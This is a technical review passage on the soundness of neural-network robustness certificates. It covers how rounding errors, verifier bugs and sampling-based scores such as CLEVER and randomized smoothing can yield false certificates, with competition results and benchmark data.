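Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification defends against this particular attack. Accuracy stays the same, but the large numbers behind the switch no longer cancel exactly. This disables the switch in about half of cases, and in the rest the switch still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

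Incomplete verifiers such as CROWN are vulnerable too. The dimmed images failed against CROWN, but Jia and Rinard designed a small artificial network for which it issued a false certificate. Verifiers often save time by merging layers whose ReLUs are always active, which is valid in exact arithmetic. The running network computes those layers one at a time, so its rounding errors are different. CROWN calculated that a particular unit could never become active, but rounding activated it and changed the label. The attack succeeded with all five PyTorch implementations.

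### Why a correct bound on the exact network is not enough

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own arithmetic by rounding outward. It stores every number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. With four decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the network in use. Their result covers interval methods and their variants, which are the usual way to guarantee such a bound. For example, suppose a network computes its margin as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5, adding from left to right in single precision. The exact margin is 0.5, but 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the network gets −0.5.

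Now suppose the verifier cancels the two large numbers first. It gets the interval [1, 1] for the sum and 0.5 for the margin, so it issues a certificate. Its calculation is correct, because the exact sum is 1, but the running network produces a number outside the interval.

A more precise verifier would not help. Double precision can represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a double-precision verifier gets [1, 1] whatever the order of operations. To account for the network's rounding, it would have to match both the network's order and its precision. In single precision with outward rounding, adding 2²⁴ and 1 gives the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2]. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum, 1, and the network's computed sum, 0.

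Copying the order of the additions is often impractical. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, even without counting a + b and b + a separately, and a neuron may add hundreds. Zombori and colleagues note that parallel hardware may not use the same order every time. Methods such as CROWN do not follow the network's operations at all, because they combine the weights of several layers.

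Szász and colleagues also used this difference as an attack, building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment. Such a network could pass verification and ordinary testing on the developer's computer, then behave differently on the customer's. They report that attacks of this kind mislead every sound verifier they knew of.

### Allowing for rounding in the network

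No fixed safety gap protects every network from rounding errors, because the size of the error depends on the network's weights and inputs. Verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, for instance, would stop many attacks that work at the very edge, but Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by more than 0.1. A fixed gap in the margin between scores also fails, because an attacker can multiply all the scores by a large number, which enlarges the errors without changing any label.

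The gap has to come from a calculation for the network in question. Murray does this for the Lipschitz test by bounding the deviation, the difference between the scores of the running network and those of the exact one. Write m̂ for the running network's margin and m for the exact margin. Let E₁ be the largest possible difference between them at the original image x, and E₂ the largest anywhere in the ball. Then for every x′ in the ball,

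m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂
   ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₂
   ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂

The verifier issues a certificate only if the last line is positive. In the invented example above, the margin is 0.50 and L·ε is 0.45, so the image passes if E₁ + E₂ is 0.002 but fails if it is 0.06.

The argument switches to the network in exact arithmetic because the Lipschitz step does not work for the network run in rounded arithmetic. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two images are, so the computed scores have no Lipschitz constant.

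The verifier finds the deviation layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error, multiplied by roughly the most that the layer can stretch a change, plus new rounding errors from the layer itself. When a neuron adds n products, the new error is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute sizes, apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation. This limit holds for any order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need to know which one the software uses. For 784 products, the factor is about 0.00005 in single precision. In half precision it is about 0.47, which is too large for a useful certificate, and Murray's certifier duly certified nothing in that format. The calculation also has to rule out overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the format.

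These worst-case limits are often far larger than the actual rounding errors. If the verifier can run the network in double precision before deployment, it can measure the error at the original image and use smaller limits for the rest of the ball. The table shows certified accuracy with no allowance for rounding, with the worst-case limits, and with the measured error and smaller limits.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | No allowance | Worst-case limits | With measurements |
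|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The allowance for rounding errors lowers the MNIST result very little but the CIFAR-10 result a great deal. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the image, while L·ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have more input values than MNIST images, and the radius is smaller, so the allowance is much larger relative to L·ε. Network size is not the main reason for the difference, because a network with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one lost only about one percentage point when trained on handwritten characters.

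The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. As expected, it rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. The proof of the method is computer-checked, but the Python program that carries it out is not, so a programming error remains possible.

### The cost of other remedies

Outward rounding can account for rounding errors in the network as well as in the verifier if the verifier adds an allowance for every operation the network performs. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, does this, but the allowances apply to each product and grow from layer to layer, so they can make the bound too loose to be useful. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, ERAN's certified accuracy was 41.26% with no allowance for rounding and 0.02% in its single-precision mode. A modified version that deliberately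 left out some of the errors reached only 3.00%. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell much less, from 97.09% to 90.46% in the single-precision mode.

In double precision, neither ERAN nor the Lipschitz certifier lost any certified accuracy, so running the network in double precision is a simple remedy where speed and memory matter little. The calculation is still needed, because false certificates still exist at extremely small radii.

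Complete verifiers are harder to repair. Jia and Rinard considered replacing the usual mixed-integer solver with an exact one, but exact solvers are slow, and the program that prepares the constraints would have to be exact too. The certificate would then apply only to a network run in exact arithmetic, which standard machine-learning libraries do not offer. They consider a solver with outward rounding more practical. *FMIPVerify*, a mixed-integer verifier that allows for floating-point errors, has been demonstrated only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

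Another approach changes the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. A quantised network restricts its weights and the values passed between layers to multiples of fixed steps. If both are multiples of 1/128, every product is a multiple of 1/16,384, and so is every sum of products. As long as the software's error stays below about 0.00003, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. Every implementation then gives the same result, regardless of the order in which it adds the products.

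The drawback of quantising a network is that the rounding steps can change labels, so a certificate for the original network does not carry over, and the verifier has to model those steps. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

A certificate can also include the conditions under which it holds. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying what a sound verifier requires of the software that runs the network. For a convolutional network, this would include the number format and the convolution method, since an analysis of ordinary sums does not cover the Winograd method. Hardware and library versions may also matter. Listing these conditions takes no computation, but the certificate may no longer hold if the owner updates a library or moves the network to another device. Murray's theory, for example,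 covers standard floating-point arithmetic but not operations that special hardware fuses.

### How much rounding affects published certified accuracies

For networks trained in the ordinary way and run in single precision, rounding probably changes published certified accuracies very little. Rounding can make a certificate false only if the image's smallest margin is almost exactly zero, and few test images have such a margin by chance. If the smallest margins of 10,000 images were spread evenly over a range of 10, only about 0.3 images would be expected to have a margin between zero and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, the largest that Jia and Rinard's search overcame. Real margins are not spread so evenly, but the estimate suggests that rounding affects a handful of images at most, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of certified accuracy.

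Verifiers also tend to leave the images most at risk uncertified, because a margin close to zero is the hardest to prove positive.

Murray's results put a firmer limit on false certificates for one MNIST network. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.31% when the certifier allowed for rounding, so at most nine of the 10,000 test images had false certificates. The limit is looser for CIFAR-10, where the certifier could not confirm 8.43 percentage points of the original 35.95% certified accuracy, although the PGD search refuted none of those certificates either.

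Such figures do not exist for the convolutional networks at the top of the certified-training tables. Their certificates mostly come from α,β-CROWN, which Murray lists among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. The published percentages are therefore good estimates, but not strict proofs about the networks as they actually run. Rounding is unlikely to explain a lead of several percentage points, but it could matter for a lead of one or two images, such as the gap between interval training and AD-CERT on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

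The estimate assumes single precision. In half precision, the relative error of an operation is about 8,000 times larger, and Murray found false certificates with radii of up to 0.009, only about 16 times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141. The estimate also assumes that the network's supplier is honest. For the network that Zombori's group altered, MIPVerify's figure was wrong by more than 95 percentage points.

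## Can verification software report robustness that is not there?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and bugs have led several well-known ones to issue false certificates. Bugs can be worse than rounding errors because they can make a verifier's bound wrong by any amount on any image.

### Why a wrong "robust" is hard to notice

When a verifier reports an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the network on that input and seeing whether the label changes. A report of robustness comes with no such input, so an outsider can refute it only by finding an adversarial example that the verifier missed. On difficult images, attacks often fail and other verifiers run out of time. When that happens, an outsider can't tell a false certificate from a true one that only the best verifier could prove.

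In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of small vision transformers. The set's creators had left out images for which PGD found an adversarial example, and no other entrant found one for the remaining images. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

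The competition used these transformers again in 2026. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and again nobody found a counterexample. On networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, ACT proved only 35 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have a method that suits transformers, but nothing in the competition could have exposed a mistake on them.

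### Planting adversarial examples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such errors. They planted adversarial examples of their choosing in small networks during training, so any certificate for those inputs has to be false. Many verifiers begin with an attack, and if the attack finds the planted example, the verifier correctly reports it without attempting a proof. The planted examples therefore have to be ones that attacks miss.

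Each network learns to sort 20 random inputs into two classes. An input is either a list of 10 numbers or a 5 by 5 image with one or three channels, and the perturbation radius is 0.2 or 0.5. For ten of the inputs, the researchers picked a random point near a corner of the ball and trained the network to misclassify it. The other ten have no planted point, so developers cannot assume that every case should fail.

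The training loss has two parts that conflict with each other. The first applies at the planted point:

max(0, score of the correct class − score of the wrong class + 0.01)

This is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier for attacks to find. The second part is adversarial training, which makes the network robust in the rest of the ball. Adversarial training normally uses only the latest attacked inputs, but here correcting the network at one point tended to make it wrong at another. So the researchers kept the attacked inputs from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them.

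Both changes mattered in tests on four versions of one network. Training on only the latest attacks produced no hidden adversarial examples. Without the 0.01 limit, the average was at most 1.2 hidden examples out of ten, compared with between 5.8 and 10 when both changes were used.

Finally, the researchers attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and discarded the cases in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted points on 26 networks, 206 remained. They lie very close to correctly classified inputs, and on one network with 25 input values and a radius of 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. A box extending that far in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ball, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

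### The false certificates

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. Three of them issued false certificates. The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split on the states of ReLUs and similar units.

| Network | Planted cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
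| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh units, three channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, one channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, three channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, although neither could handle the transformers. No verifier issued a false certificate on the 16 plain ReLU networks, which most resemble the networks in tables of certified accuracy for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

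An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The window often moves by its own width, so that successive windows don't overlap, but a network's designer can choose a smaller step. The errors with average pooling occurred because the code that computed the bounds assumed that the step always equalled the width. When it didn't, the program returned wrong bounds without warning.

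α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that the certificates were true. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still contain serious errors. Zhou and colleagues tested the benchmark by putting deliberate errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One of these errors discarded a random share of the subproblems at each round of branching. On four networks, the benchmark's planted cases revealed this error only when the share reached about 40%, so a verifier that silently skipped a third of its subproblems would have passed. A likely reason is that splitting doubles the number of subproblems,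 so unless the verifier discards almost half of them, the search keeps growing and runs out of time before it can issue a certificate.

### Logic puzzles and other known answers

Another way to know the right answer is to build the problem from a puzzle whose answer is already known. The competition's SAT ReLU set, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed, uses random formulas from a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Of the set's 100 formulas, 50 have a solution and 50 have none.

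Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs stand for the variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Such a network can use one ReLU per clause to detect a violation. For the clause above, it would be

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. Two more ReLUs per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, because

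ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The verifier has to find an input that satisfies every clause or prove that none exists. Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 problems correctly. But these networks are fully connected with a single hidden layer, so they could not have revealed the pooling error.

*Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks whose robustness is known in advance. The tests exposed a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers.

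A verifier can also check its own bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it computed. If a result falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong, even if the label never changes. This check doesn't need an adversarial example, but it can miss errors that the samples don't trigger.

### How the competition scores errors

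The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for no answer, and deducts 150 for an incorrect result. One error therefore cancels 15 correct answers, and a guess raises a tool's expected score only if the organisers are more than 93.75% likely to accept it.

An accepted answer may still be false, because the organisers usually do not know the correct one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, each tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the proofs count as correct.

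Some accepted "proofs" are not proofs, by the developers' own account. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and can report a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of image-generating networks in 2026, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, although it lost more points for two errors on the same set than it gained. On some problems, another entrant, NNV, uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

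This problem partly affects even SoundnessBench when it is part of the competition, because the competition does not yet use known answers. A false proof on a planted case counts as an error only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as an idea for future editions.

### Why the organisers changed the tolerance rule

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that violated the property to within 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results in the regular track rose from 62 to 495. The 433 additional incorrect results had counted as correct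 proofs without the tolerance, and 382 of them came from SobolBox.

A tolerance can cause a verifier to lose points for a correct answer. In the earlier two-pixel example for comparing verifiers, the smallest margin in the ball is 0.3 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1499999 this is 0.0000002, so the image is robust. If the organisers accept inputs up to 0.000001 outside the ball, the margin can fall to −0.0000018. They would then accept one of these inputs as a counterexample and deduct 150 points from a verifier that had correctly proved robustness.

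For 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. They ran the network on it in one fixed software environment and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was accepted as correct and refuted any claimed proof that the property held. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but tools that had reported a proof lost no points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The organisers' check also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample could pass with one version of the software and fail with another.

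### What the 2026 error counts measure

The regular track had 3,373 problems, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on other sets |
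| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted MNIST digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image-generating networks |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false certificates. Agate's figure probably consists mostly of missing or invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute programming error garbled the counterexamples it wrote out, and the results fit this explanation. Agate received no credit for a counterexample on any problem. On the aircraft networks, all 46 of its penalties were on problems that did have a counterexample, as would happen if it found the counterexamples but recorded them incorrectly. However, a false proof would receive the same penalty, so the count alone doesn't show which occurred.

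SoundnessBench gives a closer view, since its purpose is to expose false proofs. The 2026 version had 60 problems.

| Tool | Proofs accepted | Counterexamples accepted | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
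| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |

Five tools each have 14 accepted proofs, which suggests that the property holds for these 14 problems and that the other 46 have counterexamples. If so, the errors of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN are all on problems with counterexamples. Each error could be a false proof or an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's error is important because most published certificates for CIFAR-10 networks come from this verifier, but it is the tool's only error in more than 3,100 answers.

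### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several known methods, including bound propagation, adjustable ReLU slopes and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results among 3,108 answers.

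Of those answers, 1,161 were counterexamples, which the organisers checked by running the networks. The other 1,947 were proofs, and the clean record is weaker evidence for these. A proof can be false only if a counterexample exists, and the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. But Vibecheck itself found a counterexample for nearly all the problems known to have one, and it could not have issued a false proof where it did. α,β-CROWN found only 21 more in the regular track, so the organisers could probably have caught a false proof by Vibecheck on only a few dozen problems. Even if those 21 problems were a random sample, a record of no errors would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 13% on problems of this kind.

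The sets with known answers provide better evidence. Vibecheck solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, and on SoundnessBench it left seven problems unanswered and gave no false results. A gross error in how it handles ordinary ReLU layers is therefore unlikely. The tests provide much less evidence about unusual layers or settings, where the pooling error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT occurred. The version of α,β-CROWN entered in the 2024 competition had that error, so even a human-written verifier with a strong record can have errors of this kind.

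### Proofs that another program can check

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. An error in the verifier would then produce a proof that fails the check, so users would need to trust only the checker.

In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.14, branch and bound split the ball by the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5. If that margin were at most 0, the pixel limit x2 ≥ 0.26 would give 0.02 ≤ 0, which is false. A similar contradiction rules out a margin of at most 0 in the other part.

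In general, the verifier records how it split the ball and, for each part, which inequalities to add together and what to multiply them by. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole ball and that each sum is a contradiction. This check can use exact fractions, and it doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or multipliers.

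The amount of work depends on how much branching the image needs. An image that needs no splits has a short proof, but β-CROWN needed an average of more than 200,000 branches per problem in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier. A proof would have to cover every part left after the splitting, and the verifier would have to store these parts or pass them to the checker as it ran. Some parts might also fail an exact check because the verifier rounded when computing their bounds and the true bound is slightly below zero.

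Proof checking still covers only some verifiers. Omri Isac and colleagues published a proof-producing verifier in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods are tied to a particular verifier, so they can't check the certificates of most other tools. The competition does not require proofs of robustness. Kaulen and colleagues described requiring them as a longer-term goal in the 2025 competition report, and Ladner and colleagues repeated that goal in 2026.

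Another option is to prove once that the verifier itself is correct. Tobler and colleagues did this for the Lipschitz certifier that Murray used to study rounding, which performs a short calculation. α,β-CROWN would be much harder to prove correct because it combines a large library, GPU code and sometimes an external solver.

A checked proof covers only the network description given to the checker. If that description assumes exact arithmetic, rounding in the running network could still change the label.

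## How much do robustness scores and probabilistic certificates guarantee?

The verifiers described so far calculate bounds that hold for every input in a ball. Other methods draw random samples, which works on networks of any size but leaves some uncertainty. A robustness score such as CLEVER estimates a safe radius around an image, but the probability that the estimate is wrong is unknown. Randomized smoothing produces certificates that can be false, but the user chooses the maximum probability of a false certificate in advance.

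### How CLEVER estimates a safe radius

The Lipschitz test can certify a radius of at most the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L. The smallest valid L is hard to compute for a large network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore estimated it from random samples and called the resulting radius the CLEVER score.

The L in question is the length of the longest gradient anywhere in a ball around the image. For each rival class, the method works as follows:

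1. Pick 1,024 random points in the ball and compute the gradient of the margin over the rival class at each one.
2. Keep the length of the longest gradient.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end as L.
5. Divide the margin at the original image by L.

The smallest result over all rival classes is the score, which cannot exceed the radius of the sampled ball.

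Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. If the maxima of large random samples settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, which fits this case because gradient lengths in the ball have a maximum. Fitting this distribution lets the method extrapolate beyond the longest gradient sampled. In a statistical test, the maxima were consistent with it for nearly all images.

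The score was still too large for some images. On a simple CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score against the most likely wrong class was 0.599, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reached that class at an average distance of 0.262. On Inception-v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs, the score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, and on most networks the average score was below the attack's average distance.

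### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the score can be wrong by far more. He put a staircase function in front of a fragile network to round each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255. Image files already store pixels as multiples of 1/255, so the network gives them the same labels and is about as fragile as before. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point CLEVER samples. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

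CLEVER's theory applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it does not cover a staircase with sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. This makes the constant finite but huge, and random points still almost never land on a ramp if the ramps are narrow enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If ramps take up one part in 10¹¹ of each step, there is a 98% chance that none of these values lands on a ramp.

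Gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero can have the same effect without anyone intending it. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied a known way around masked gradients. The evaluator runs the staircase normally but computes the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, and neither of the two masking layers inflated the score. The average score against the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without a masking layer, 0.102 with coarse colour rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

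The reply solves the problem when the evaluator knows which layer hides the gradient, and it states that CLEVER is meant for people with full access to the network. Goodfellow had already accepted that the score might be reasonable in that case. His objection about unnoticed failures still applies when the evaluator doesn't know about the masking.

Even without masking, the score is not a certificate because, in Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A certificate needs a value of L at least as large as the norm of every gradient in the ball, and sampling can miss the largest one. Suppose the margin is 2 and the estimate of L is 4, which gives a score of 0.5. If the gradient norm reaches 20 in a tiny region that the samples missed, the Lipschitz test guarantees a radius of only 0.1. A good statistical fit doesn't rule this out, because it describes only the sampled gradients.

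### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but it estimates a share of votes instead of a maximum. A region that receives one in a billion samples can change a vote share by only a billionth, even if it contains the largest gradient. Statistical bounds on the sampling error therefore hold for any network.

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the network would choose most often if someone added Gaussian noise to the image. This noise is an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certification procedure has five steps:

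1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true vote share. The chance that p is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise, certify the candidate label within the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

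Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. Step 2 needs fresh copies because the votes that selected the candidate are likely to overstate its support.

The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all networks that give the candidate a vote share of p, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its vote share after the move is

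Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at d = 0.5, to 63% at d = 1.0 and to 50% at d = 1.16. The candidate keeps at least as large a share with every other network, so it still has a majority anywhere inside the radius.

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from p alone, but a smoothed classifier can still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, they constructed one that never changes its label, although the formula gives it a radius as close to zero as they like.

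The number of samples also limits the radius. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, p is about 0.989 and the radius falls slightly, from 1.163 to 1.145. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be only about 0.99. If all n copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound on its true share is still only α^(1/n), or 0.99993 for 100,000 copies, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same procedure on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, where the cap is 3.2σ, or 0.8.

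The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and architecture affect only the running time. In 2019, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on one GPU, or about 42 hours for the full test set. The method was the first to certify networks on full-size ImageNet photographs with useful accuracy. An ordinary network classifies very noisy images poorly, so researchers usually train it on noisy images first.

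### The certificate covers the vote

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it can be true even if the underlying network changes its label very close to the image. Anyone who certifies the smoothed classifier but then runs the network once per image has no guarantee. To use the certificate, they have to run the network on noisy copies of the image and count the votes for every prediction. With 100 copies, this takes at least 100 times as much computation.

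Even then, the program in use only approximates the smoothed classifier, because it counts a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues made their program abstain unless one label is clearly ahead, which keeps the chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's below α. An attacker can use this rule to make the program abstain inside the certified radius. In the example above, moving the image by 1.0 can leave the correct label with 63% of the votes. A result of 63 to 37 is too close at α = 0.001, so the program would abstain and the user would get no label, even though the certificate is still true.

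### How many certificates may be false?

With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten. If the chance were exactly 0.1% for every image, at least one certificate would almost certainly be false.

The real number of false certificates is probably much lower. At a published radius such as 0.5, an image can have a false certificate only if its true vote share is below the level required for that radius. The chance of a false certificate approaches 0.1% only if the share is just below that level, and it falls quickly for lower shares.

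Cohen and colleagues call the measured share of certified images "approximate certified accuracy" and give a formula that corrects it for certificates that may be false. If a classifier scores 61% on 10,000 images, the formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 60.8%, with 99.9% confidence. The uncertainty therefore matters little for the overall score, but the formula doesn't identify which certificates are false.

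A user who needs all 10,000 certificates to be true can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each image. The chance of any false certificate is then at most 0.1%, and the cap on the radius falls only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Rerunning the procedure and keeping the best result weakens the guarantee, because the largest radius from ten runs has up to about a 1% chance of being false.

These probabilities concern only the random noise and don't cover rounding errors.

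### Shortcuts that lose the guarantee

Drawing 100,000 samples per image is slow, so some methods predict the radius instead. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares radii predicted by a trained model with radii from sampling. The predictions were too large for 19% to 23% of test images, with an average error of 27% to 37% in those cases. A predicted radius, like a CLEVER score, isn't a certificate, though it may be useful for quick comparisons.

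*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the absolute changes to all pixel values sum to at most 3.0), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. A radius calculated this way is guaranteed to hold for the real network only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

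A small change in how a program counts votes can also make certificates false. Some methods discard the noisy copies on which the network is unsure, then compute the vote share among the rest. Suppose the program discards nine copies out of ten, and the candidate label gets 90% of the remaining votes. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the candidate got only 9% of all copies, and the rival got 1%. The proof requires these shares of the total, because the number of discarded copies can change as the image changes.

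A valid radius comes from the general form of Cohen's formula, which uses separate shares for the leading class and the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this form can certify an image even when p₁ is below one half. With p₁ = 0.09 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.49σ, well under half the false radius.

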